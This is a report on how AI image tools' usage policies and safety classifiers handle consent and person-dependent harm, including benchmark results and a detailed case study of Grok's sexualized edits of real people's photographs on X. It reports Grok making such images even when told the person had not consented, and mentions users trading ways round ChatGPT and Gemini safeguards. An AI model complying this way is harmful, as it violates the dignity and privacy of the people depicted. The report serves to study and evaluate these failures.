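AI companies' usage policies are mostly no longer organised by type of content. Of the 15 headings in Anthropic's universal standards, only the one on sexually explicit material still names a type of content. OpenAI's main headings include "Protect people" and "Respect privacy". *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by OpenAI's head of model behavior, describes a similar change for image generation, from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. The complaint that policies prohibit types of content rather than harm fits Midjourney best. One of its four main rules is "SFW content only" (safe for work), and it tells users to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing" material, which is close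 to Feinberg's idea of offence.

Headings can still affect how people read an unclear clause. Anthropic places NCII under cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, while Stability AI, which makes image models, places it under sexually explicit content in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Neither heading changes what the clause prohibits, but a moderator at Stability AI might infer that an intimate image has to be explicit and allow the swimwear edit. Anthropic's heading draws a moderator's attention to the picture's effect on the colleague.

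Content still matters in the rules about people. Under OpenAI's and Google's policies, the colleague's lack of consent to a picture counts mainly when the picture is intimate or deceptive. Otherwise, she has to rely on broader harassment or privacy rules. Luma AI's upload rule comes closest to making her agreement sufficient on its own. Most of the policies therefore protect her likeness best when the content is sexual, and that protection does not cover the labelled protest picture.

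### From the written rule to enforcement

A usage policy sets out what users may do. The companies publish separate guidance on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Neither kind of document shows how often a model or filter handles a case correctly.

The companies warn users not to infer the rules from what the software blocks. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. Midjourney warns that an input may break the rules even if nothing blocks it, and Luma AI says that its automated moderation may miss violations.

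A company may require consent without checking for it. Luma AI requires "documented" consent for sexualized depictions, but its policy does not say who must see the document. Its users promise that they have the necessary permissions and take sole responsibility for what they generate. OpenAI's video generator, like Google's Try-On, also relied on the user's word. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that they had consent.

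Meta has a stronger check, but only for photographs that users supply to improve AI images of themselves. According to its verification terms (Meta, 2025), software compares these with live photographs the users took during setup, which can confirm that the user is the person pictured. This would keep the colleague's portrait out of that feature, but it could not show whether she had agreed to an edit by someone else.

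Other procedures depend on the person objecting. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, which covers its older 4o image generator, OpenAI offered public figures a form to opt out of being depicted. xAI lets the person shown in an intimate image, or an authorized representative, report it without an account, and promises to remove prohibited images within 48 hours of a valid request. Google's form for reporting misuse of a likeness cannot be used to request removal, so the colleague would have to file a separate report for that. All these procedures require her to know the picture exists, or at least to suspect that someone might make one.

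## Classifiers: what safety categories cover and how they score in tests

People can report a picture only after someone has made it, so until then much depends on classifiers. A classifier can enforce a rule about consent only if one of its categories covers the case and its input contains enough information to tell whether that category applies. Published taxonomies list the categories, and published tests give some idea of how well classifiers apply them. However, most test material is harmful in ways that a careful viewer or reader could recognize without knowing anything about the people involved.

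### Which categories need a fact about a person

In their audit of 17 taxonomies, Egal and Taskin coded each definition by what it describes, not by what a moderator must know to apply it. Llama Guard's categories for erotica and defamation both count as output, although a moderator can recognize erotica by reading it but usually cannot recognize a false accusation that way.

The table sorts the main categories of five taxonomies by what a moderator has to know. It leaves out categories that have little to do with the people in an output, such as specialized advice. AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and ShieldGemma is a Google classifier.

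| Taxonomy | Content usually settles it | A fact about a person may decide it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool (13 categories) | Sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate, illicit advice | Harassment (is it unwelcome?); sexual content involving minors (age) |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 (14) | Erotica, hate, self-harm, weapons, most crimes | Privacy (is the information public?); defamation (is it true?); child sexual exploitation (age) |
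| AILuminate (12) | Sexual content, hate, self-harm, weapons, most crimes | Privacy; defamation; child sexual exploitation |
| ShieldGemma, first version (4) | Sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content | Harassment |
| Azure AI Content Safety (4) | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | No separate category |

The division is rough. A threat can be obvious harassment from its wording, and a small child in a picture is obviously a child.

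None of the five classifiers has a category for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The closest is Llama Guard's category for sex-related crimes, which includes "visual" sexual harassment. A broad reading might cover the swimwear edit of the colleague's portrait, but the classifier would still need evidence that she had not agreed. Only one definition in the audit mentions image-based sexual abuse. It belongs to CAREBench, a child-safety benchmark, and covers requests for such abuse, including AI manipulation of real photographs.

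ShieldGemma 2, which checks images, also accepts a policy from its user. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave it a policy with ten categories. The categories mention targeted harassment, invasion of privacy and "sexualized abuse", but not consent.

A category can sometimes be worded so that a classifier needs fewer facts to apply it. Aegis, a taxonomy from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has a category for content that requests, mentions or contains personally identifiable information. A classifier can apply this category without knowing whether an address is public, but it would flag the woman's party invitation and the note to her courier as well as the message to her violent former husband. A classifier using Llama Guard's privacy category, which is limited to non-public information, would not flag the invitation, provided it could tell that the woman had chosen to share her address.

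Microsoft's categories for Azure are broader. Microsoft lists stalking, bullying and intimidation under violence, together with weapons and terrorism, so a moderator cannot tell from the label "violence" that someone is being stalked. According to Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels*, the system also grades each category from "safe" to "high". These grades are unlikely to help with consent, since a consensual explicit photograph would presumably get a higher sexual score than the colleague's swimwear picture. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes tools that let customers define their own categories, including one that scans both images and text. A customer could therefore add a category for NCII, but the classifier would be applying it to the same pixels, with no added information about consent.

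OpenAI's tool covers fewer categories for images than for text. At launch, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it checked images for violence, self-harm and sexual content. It did not check them for harassment or sexual content involving minors, the two areas where a fact about a person matters most. OpenAI offers approved organizations a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

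### When a classifier needs outside facts

Meta warns that Llama Guard may need up-to-date facts to classify content under its defamation, intellectual property and elections categories. The warning appears in both *Llama Guard 3 8B* and the page for Llama Guard 4. Meta recommends "more complex systems" for uses highly sensitive to these hazards.

Such a system might include a web search, which could settle when an election takes place and might show whether a court convicted the man whom a user calls a thief. Privacy is not on Meta's list, although its definition depends on whether information is public. A search could find the woman's address on a public web page. If it found nothing, the address would probably be private, but the classifier still could not determine whether she wanted the recipient to have it.

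Consent is even harder to check, because people rarely publish a record of what they have agreed to. None of Llama Guard's 14 categories matches Meta's own rule against impersonating someone without consent.

### What general scores measure

Meta publishes these results for Llama Guard 4 when it checks a model's responses:

| Material | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
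| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| Prompts with one image | 41% | 9% |
| Prompts with several images | 61% | 9% |

If 100 of 2,000 responses to prompts with one image were unsafe, then at these rates the classifier would catch 41 of them and wrongly flag 171 of the other 1,900. A company that blocked everything the classifier flagged would block about four safe responses for every unsafe one.

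Except in the row for other languages, the figures are averages over 13 categories. Meta gives no separate results for privacy or defamation, so the figures don't show whether the classifier does worse where it needs outside facts.

Scores also depend heavily on the test. Meta originally reported a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 on English responses. On the newer test, the differences Meta reports between the two versions imply that the same classifier has a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 14%.

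The best systems in *BELLS-O* detected 93–96% of harmful material in its content moderation tests. *BELLS-O* covers 33 systems from 17 developers, but it kept only clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests. It also did not check whether harmful claims in the responses were true, on the grounds that a classifier's task is to recognize harmful intent and types of content, "not to audit factual accuracy". The high scores therefore show that good classifiers can recognize a plainly harmful request, but not how often a classifier would mistake a true accusation for a false one.

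*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. OpenAI's tool agreed with the human labels on 89.2% of them, and the other two classifiers on 73.5% and 59.0%. Agreement can be high even when recall is low. If only 40 of the 400 images were unsafe, a classifier that called everything safe would agree with the human labels 90% of the time. The only labels were "safe" and "unsafe", so agreement with them does not show that a classifier could recognize missing consent.

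### Harmful pictures that look ordinary

Classifiers can miss harm even when the evidence is in the picture. Zhu and colleagues tested what they call functional visual harm, the risk from what a picture enables, beyond what it depicts. Such a picture can be dangerous without any nudity or gore. In one of their examples, a hospital-style handout tells people with potentially serious symptoms to monitor themselves at home. In another, a laboratory certificate declares water safe although the measurements on the certificate exceed the stated limits.

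The researchers had AI agents draft 750 requests for such pictures and kept 669. Each request that reached human review went to five people, and at least four had to accept it. The reviewers checked, among other things, that the request had a clear harmful objective and did more than mention a sensitive topic.

Even so, the 11 image generators in the test refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, and Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image least often, at 0.45%. The generators usually produced what the request asked for. Their pictures averaged 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how fully they realized the intended harm. AI models gave these scores, but the scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 300 pictures.

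Zhu and colleagues then tested whether safety detectors could recognize the results. They used 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones:

| Detector | Input | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Image | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Image | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Image | 20.4% | 1% |
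| Llama Guard 4 | Request and image | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | Image | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, one overall judgment | Image | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, separate conditions | Image | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so a flag was almost no evidence that a picture was harmful. Llama Guard 4's recall roughly tripled, with no false positives, when it also received the user's request, because the request often makes clear what a picture is for.

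Missing categories explain only part of the failure. ShieldGemma 2, Shieldstral and GPT-5.4 (when it made one overall judgment) all used the same written policy, which covered every type of harm in the benchmark, but their recall still ranged from 5.6% to 62.6%.

#### Checking conditions separately

The last row of the table comes from a method that Zhu and colleagues call condition-decomposed detection. They sorted the harmful pictures by function: guiding a dangerous action, fabricating evidence, simulating an interface or conversation, borrowing someone's authority, or packaging harmful material persuasively. For each function they wrote three conditions and an exception. For borrowed authority, the conditions are roughly these:

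- The picture invokes an institution, an expert or a similar authority.
- Its claim or recommendation is visibly misleading, dangerous or abusive.
- The authority makes that claim or recommendation more credible.

The exception applies if the picture clearly refutes, satirizes or criticizes the claim. The hospital handout meets all three conditions, while a normal hospital leaflet meets the first but not the second. A model that makes a single overall judgment may count the handout's professional appearance in its favor, whereas separate conditions require it to check the medical advice itself.

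The model first checks the conditions and exceptions for all five functions in one call. It classifies a picture as unsafe if the picture meets all three conditions for at least one function and no exception applies. If the picture seems safe, the model looks for evidence it may have overlooked, and a further call verifies anything it finds. The model can repeat this search for up to two rounds, but it averaged 1.57 calls per picture.

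This raised GPT-5.4's recall from 62.6% to 90.8%, and that of Qwen3-VL, a much smaller model, from 49.8% to 80.4%. Some of the improvement may come from calling the model several times, since the overall judgment used only one call. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much each part contributed.

The false positive rate of zero is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The test used only 200 harmless pictures, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Those pictures were also fairly easy to classify. They took the same forms as the harmful ones, such as guides, notices and documents, but the researchers had designed them around everyday, educational and administrative content.

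#### What this means for absent third parties

Most of the cases in FVH-Bench concern deception or dangerous instructions, and bad medical advice is the largest of its ten risk areas. One area combines targeted harassment with hate and extremism, and another covers sexual content and exploitation. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that detectors built around obviously harmful imagery miss other kinds of harm, but it provides less evidence about person-dependent harm.

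The people who follow the handout's advice are also usually absent from the conversation. But the advice is dangerous whoever reads it, and consent would not make it safe. The picture also contains the evidence, which is why a better method could find so much more of it.

The same method could not do this for the swimwear edit. Its conditions might be that the picture shows a real person, that the edit is intimate and that the person did not agree. GPT-5.4 could probably judge whether the edit was intimate, and sometimes whether the person was real. But the picture doesn't show whether she agreed, so repeated checks would not help and the error bound would still apply. Zhu and colleagues' rules have a similar limit. They instruct the model to rely on visible evidence and not to invent facts about a picture's origin or authenticity, so a forged certificate with no visible signs of forgery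 could pass.

### Edits of uploaded pictures

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far image-editing systems take the picture into account as well as the instruction. They paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe images, in 11 risk categories, with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three reduced risk, for example by blurring identifying details, and three asked for something unsafe. Because every image had the same instructions, any consistent difference in treatment had to come from the images.

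The systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor, one online and one run locally. Google and OpenAI have since released newer image models, so the results may not describe their current products.

The Google and OpenAI systems paid far more attention to the instruction than to the picture:

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
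| Refused unsafe instructions | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Refused neutral edits of unsafe images | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Refused risk-reducing edits of unsafe images | 20.2% | 20.5% |

When the instruction was unsafe, the image's safety made almost no difference. The online Qwen editor blocked about 7% of all requests, and the local one blocked none.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that brightening an unsafe photograph may add no new harm, so refusing a neutral edit is not always right. The refusals of edits that reduce risk are harder to defend. One of those instructions asks the system to blur sensitive, private or identifying details, which could protect the person in the picture.

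The image itself affected the systems' decisions mainly when it was sexual. Averaged over all nine instructions, Google's system allowed 65.2% of edits to safe images in the sexual category but only 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. OpenAI's system allowed 60.4% and 14.8%, respectively. Even the online Qwen editor blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images. Hateful images were not restricted in this way. In the hate category, OpenAI's system allowed slightly more edits to unsafe images (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%).

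Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because companies have had nudity detectors for years, while hate depends more on context. Their selection of images may also have contributed. Within each category, they chose the unsafe images with the highest scores from OpenAI's moderation tool. They used a version from the tool's launch, which did not check images for hate, so an image in the hate category may have been chosen for its violence rather than for being especially hateful.

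The test includes nothing like the swimwear edit. Yang and colleagues needed instructions that would suit every image, so no instruction asks for a change of clothes. The colleague's staff portrait is a safe image, and the instruction to change her clothes can be politely worded, so a system that checks for unsafe pictures or unsafe wording could find neither.

The wording of an unsafe instruction may strongly affect whether a system refuses it. OpenAI's system refused every request that used one unsafe instruction but allowed a third of those that used another, although a text classifier had given both instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that the system was reacting to particular words.

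### Tests that ask about the person

In their study of Grok, Fontana and colleagues had a multimodal model, Qwen3.5, describe the people whom users had targeted. In this small comparison, the model identified visible facts more accurately than facts about a person's life. Checked against human annotations, it was right about the number of targets in 96% of cases and about whether a person looked feminine, masculine or androgynous in 99.5%, but its accuracy was only 52% for the person's public role, such as celebrity or private individual. They point out that a person's role often has to be looked up, and the model had no web search.

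The comparison is not entirely fair because there were more roles than gender presentations to choose from, some roles overlap, and the annotators often disagreed about roles. Still, the model did worst on roles, which were the hardest to determine from the images.

Qwen3.5 also searched the conversations for sexualized edits of real people. It flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and a human reviewer rejected about 42% of these. Its recall was about 98% in a validation sample of 200 conversations, but this probably overstates its recall on the full collection, because half of the sample was flagged, compared with about 5% of the collection. If the model missed one case among the sample's 100 unflagged conversations, the same rate would mean roughly 470 missed cases in the full collection. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but the true recall could be well below 98%.

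Even determining whether a picture shows a real person can be difficult, and Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open technical problem in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. An edited photograph may contain someone's real likeness, while a fully generated face may resemble a real one only in part. Mai and colleagues describe a study that measured how similar synthetic faces were to the real faces in the training data and set a threshold for a match. Some of the supposed matches had no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed about whether others looked alike. Existing legal guidance does not specify how close a resemblance has to be.

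The most direct test of the problem would keep the picture and the instruction fixed and vary only the person's identity or consent. None of the tests above does this, and a brief search of preprints found no other that does. Researchers could submit the same portrait and swimwear instruction with different explanations, saying that the picture shows the user, a friend who has agreed, or a colleague who does not know. This could show whether the explanation affects the output of a system that receives the whole conversation. It would be of little use for a classifier that receives only the image, since its input would never change.

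A consent test could follow the example of the Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 hate speech benchmark that includes harmless counterparts to hateful memes, so that a classifier has to consider the picture and the words together. Such a test would still measure only how a system responds to what users tell it, and some users would lie.

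## A deployed system: Grok's edits of real people's photographs

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok for a very large number of edits like the swimwear edit. Grok has its own account on X, so a user could tag it under someone else's photograph and ask for an altered version, which Grok then posted in the same public thread. Fontana and colleagues explain that someone who wanted a sexual fake used to need a special tool, a photograph to upload, and somewhere to share the result, but on X they only had to post one public reply.

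### The wave of requests

In May 2025, Grok was already posting edited pictures in response to requests such as "remove her clothes", according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*. After an investigative report exposed this, Grok began to answer similar requests with "I can't help with that." At the end of the year, X added an "edit image" option to photographs.

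The new wave may have started with adult content creators who had Grok sexualize their own photographs as advertising. Other users soon did the same to women who had not consented. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* attributes this account to Copyleaks, a company that detects manipulated media. Interest surged on December 31, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

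Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, was one of the women affected. On New Year's Eve she posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini and assumed it would refuse. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reported that nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

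A ban on nudity gives a woman little protection if it permits images of her in a translucent bikini. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok's account typically refused to make nude images but complied with requests for revealing clothes. Reuters reviewed the public requests made to Grok over ten minutes on January 2 and found 102 attempts to put someone in a bikini. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases, some of them with translucent or "dental-floss-style" bikinis. It complied partly in seven more, sometimes by stripping a woman to her underwear but going no further.

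WIRED's *Grok is being used to mock and strip women* describes a review of 500 Grok images from January 6 to 9. In about 5% of them, users had told Grok to put a woman in religious or cultural clothing or to remove it. Indian saris and modest Islamic dress were the most common examples. No nudity filter would flag a picture of a woman in a hijab, but if a stranger added the hijab to mock her, she has much the same complaint as the colleague in the staff photograph.

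### What the early counts measured

Several people tried to count the images during the wave. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts. Bloomberg reported her count in a story that The Star reprinted as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images without filtering by content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of the same size and extrapolated to all 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days.

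| Count | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | Images of people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
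| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% of 20,000, or about 3 million in total |

Oh also found that the other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. Her figure for Grok was about 85 times as high.

Much of the difference between the percentages comes from what people counted. The Center's definition, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes, includes anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". The newspaper's figure covers only women. Sampling error matters much less, because in a random sample of 20,000 it would usually move a figure of 65% by less than one percentage point.

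Labelling errors could matter more, since AI models did most of the sorting. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini and confirmed the proportions by examining 100 images by hand. Conger and colleagues ran two models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then reviewed a selection by hand. The second model appears to have been OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no category for NCII.

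These counts therefore have the same limitation as the filters, since they measure a content category and not the number of people wronged. The Center did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center could not tell which images were edits, whether a photograph had already been sexualized, or whether the person had agreed. If a woman posted a holiday snapshot of herself in a bikini and asked Grok to remove a stranger from the background, the result would count as sexualized, but a picture of a woman whom a stranger had put in a hijab would not.

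The Center also found 101 sexualized images of apparent children in its sample, which suggests more than 23,000 overall.

Bouchaud found early on that 97.5% of the replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. This figure does not show how often users edited other people's pictures, because the replies included questions and other requests, and only a quarter or somewhat more of all mentions asked for an image. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that by January, creators editing their own pictures made up much of the visible feed, so a fair number of the sexualized images may have been consensual.

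Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that some users treated her pictures as permission to sexualize her in ways she had not agreed to. Grok's edits put her in fetish outfits and contorted her body, and one user, alluding to her having survived cancer, asked Grok to make her bald. She wrote a post telling Grok that she did not consent to its altering her photographs, but "it does not work," she said. The post publicly stated her lack of consent, which an image alone cannot show.

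### X's January rule

X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, on January 8 or 9 depending on the report. On January 14 it announced that it had blocked "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to the statement quoted in Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The block applied to all users, including subscribers. X also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

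X's rule adds a condition about the person, that they are real, to a content category defined by what the clothing looks like. Users can therefore put an invented character in a bikini, but the rule makes no exception for real people who consent.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). This is the best evidence that X could reduce the abuse quickly, but it isn't clear which measure caused the drop. The low figure comes from the day before X announced the block and the day of the announcement, so X may have switched the block on earlier or used other filters. The limit to subscribers can explain why Grok made fewer images, but it would explain a lower *share* only if subscribers asked for different things from everyone else.

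Users could still get similar images. Conger and colleagues reported that after the announcement Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also covered only part of the service. On January 15, according to a timeline by Futurism (2026), Grok's separate app and website were still making photorealistic nude images of real people.

### Telling Grok that someone has not agreed

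The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Reuters then tested whether Grok would take a lack of consent into account. Nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not for full nudity or sex acts. They told Grok made-up stories in which the photographs showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

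In mid-January Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts from reporters. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. One reporter described a shy male colleague who would hate to see himself in a bikini. After Grok made the picture, the reporter added that the man had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, and Grok made two more pictures of him.

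In a second round in late January, Grok produced images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%). This was down from 82%, but with so few prompts the difference could be chance. Grok replied that a request was inappropriate in only seven cases. The other failures were error messages, no response, or pictures of somebody else.

These results do not contradict the fall that AI Forensics measured. Reuters noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same numbers, and its own test examined how the chatbot responded to requests. The test was also small and used deliberately extreme stories. But in these conversations Grok was clearly told the missing fact and usually made the picture anyway. The error bound applies to classifiers that see only content, so it does not excuse these edits.

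### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made the most careful count a few weeks later. After X declined their request for official access to its data, they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's page of replies at random times each day between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and retrieved the latest conversations, usually about 20 at a time. This gave them 2,039,067 conversations containing about 5.9 million posts. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

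#### Finding the cases

Qwen3.5, the model that searched the conversations, checked whether the user in each one had explicitly asked for sexualized or intimate imagery of a real person and whether Grok had complied. Qwen3.5 checked compliance by comparing the original picture with the result. One researcher then reviewed the 2,643 conversations it had flagged and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. The team used a single reviewer to spare others from seeing disturbing material.

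To check how far other reviewers would agree, three researchers separately labelled a sample of 200 conversations. Their agreement (1 would be perfect) was 0.725 on whether the user had made such a request and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied. Fontana and colleagues call this substantial but add that it does not show one reviewer's decisions can stand for everyone's. Some disagreements arose because a picture was missing. Others were about whether the original and the edit showed the same person, or whether an image was intimate at all. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave "intimate" undefined, so moderators applying them would probably have similar disagreements.

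The 3.05% is not directly comparable with the earlier 53% or 65%. The January counts could include a picture just because it showed someone in a bikini, while the Delft study counted only cases with an explicit request, a picture of a real person and a result that matched the request. All the Delft data date from after X's January measures, so without comparable earlier data the researchers could not say whether those measures had reduced the abuse. The 3.05% also does not show how often Grok refused, because the sample contains only conversations in which it made an image.

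The cases appeared throughout the period, usually at a few percent of each day's image conversations, with a peak of slightly above 6%. The researchers found at least one confirmed case for 839 of the 19,998 users who had requested images. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active for 20.3%. X could therefore have prevented a good part of the abuse by acting on users' histories, without improving its judgment of any single picture, though it would still have missed the 669 users with only one case each.

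#### The edits

To find out what users had asked for, the researchers had a language model group written summaries of the cases into recurring types and then score every case against each type. Most cases fitted more than one:

| Type of edit | Share of the 1,526 cases |
|---|---|
| Making clothes more revealing | 60.4% |
| Changing to a sexualized outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothes or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
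| Swapping in a particular costume | 28.4% |
| Adding effects, props or other people | 25.5% |
| Changing the pose or angle | 20.2% |
| Changing the material or its transparency | 14.7% |
| Enlarging or altering parts of the body | 10.3% |
| Altering the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
| Replacing clothes with swimwear | 5.2% |
| Changing the face or its expression | 5.1% |

The percentages are approximate because they depend on one model's reading of another model's summaries. A stricter scoring rule typically lowered each percentage by about 5% of its value and barely changed their order. "Removing clothes" was often less extreme than it sounds. For example, one request was to unbutton a denim shirt.

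Many of these instructions, such as a request for a shorter hem or a different angle, would look harmless on their own. In a costume swap, the user typically supplied a picture of the target and one of an outfit and asked Grok to combine them, so the wording of the request could be innocent. One user asked Grok to add a "cute twink boyfriend" embracing the person in a photograph. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a filter that checks only for sexual keywords or nudity would probably miss much of this, and that checks need to cover the whole conversation, including every picture in it.

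The grouping also produced a twelfth type, "Non-Consensual/Forced Change". The researchers dropped it because it largely described the whole collection rather than a particular kind of request. In this material, lack of consent could accompany any type of edit.

#### The targets

Most cases (85.9%) had one target, and 80.9% of the targets looked feminine. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7%, adult content creators 6.2% and politicians 5.3%. The remaining 16.7% had some other role.

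Qwen3.5 often got people's roles wrong, so the shares for roles are much less reliable than those for gender presentation. The researchers think the true share of private individuals may be higher. Among the people the model named, a singer and an actress appeared most often, in 28 conversations each, followed by Donald Trump with 20. Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

A rule that protected only famous people would have left out a large share of the victims. It would have been easier to apply, though, because a system can check a face against a list of celebrities, which wouldn't include a colleague from the staff directory.

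#### First-person and third-person requests

Fontana and colleagues had only the wording of the requests as evidence of consent. One researcher sorted the requests into 57 in the first person ("me") and 1,469 in the third ("her"). Counting none of the first-person cases as abuse lowers the rate only from 3.05% to 2.94%.

The wording is weaker evidence about each of the 1,469. Even an explicit statement can mislead. In the Reuters test, reporters told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented, but those people were colleagues taking part in the test. Anyone who sorted those conversations by their wording would have labelled them all non-consensual.

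Most of the 1,469 were probably still non-consensual. Nobody required these users to explain themselves, so they had little reason to pretend to be someone else. If X made Grok refuse edits of "her" and allow edits of "me", users could learn to write "me" within a day. The wording may therefore be a good way to estimate how much abuse has occurred, but not to prevent it.

### The rest of 2026

Later evidence consists mostly of single investigations and legal claims, which do not give a rate. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform. Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that xAI sued a man in July over sexualized images of adults and children that he had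 made with Grok. By then the company's written policy also banned undressing real people.

In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now the parent company, over the images. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and the cases are unresolved (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

### Did Grok fail because its safeguards were weak?

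Perhaps the content categories mattered little, and xAI did not try hard enough to enforce any rule. Much of the evidence supports this. AI Forensics noted that plain requests worked, so users did not have to trick Grok. Grok had been able to refuse such requests after the May 2025 scandal. In the Reuters test, it usually ignored direct statements that the person pictured had not consented.

Simple filters might have stopped many of the requests. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined about 1,625 requests from one hour on January 7. More than half contained similar or repeated language that served only to undress or degrade people, which a platform could detect and block. CIR had searched for the requests by keyword, so its collection probably makes the abuse look more repetitive than it was. A keyword filter would also have been less reliable at detecting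 the costume swaps that the Delft researchers found later.

When Bloomberg tested ChatGPT in January, the chatbot replied that it could not edit photographs of real people "to change their clothing into sexualised attire". This rule, much like the one X adopted a week later, applies whether or not the person has agreed. In the Reuters test, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every prompt, usually with a warning about consent. CIR observed that ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana had been abused on a large scale "far less visibly" than Grok, and concluded that even basic safeguards can work.

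Those safeguards were not secure. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarizes a December 2025 WIRED report about Reddit users who exchanged techniques for making Google's and OpenAI's chatbots put clothed women in bikinis. *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes one exchange, in a community devoted to evading AI safeguards, in which a user asked for such a picture and another promptly supplied it. People could therefore get the same kind of picture from these products, though some had to get around the safeguards first.

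"Less visible" also does not necessarily mean less common. Grok posted its pictures in public, where researchers could collect them by the thousand. ChatGPT and Gemini normally reply in private, so outsiders see a picture only if the user shares it. Some of the difference between the products may therefore come from how many pictures outsiders could count. But the public posting did harm of its own, because it showed the pictures to other users and, as in Yukari's case, encouraged them to join in.

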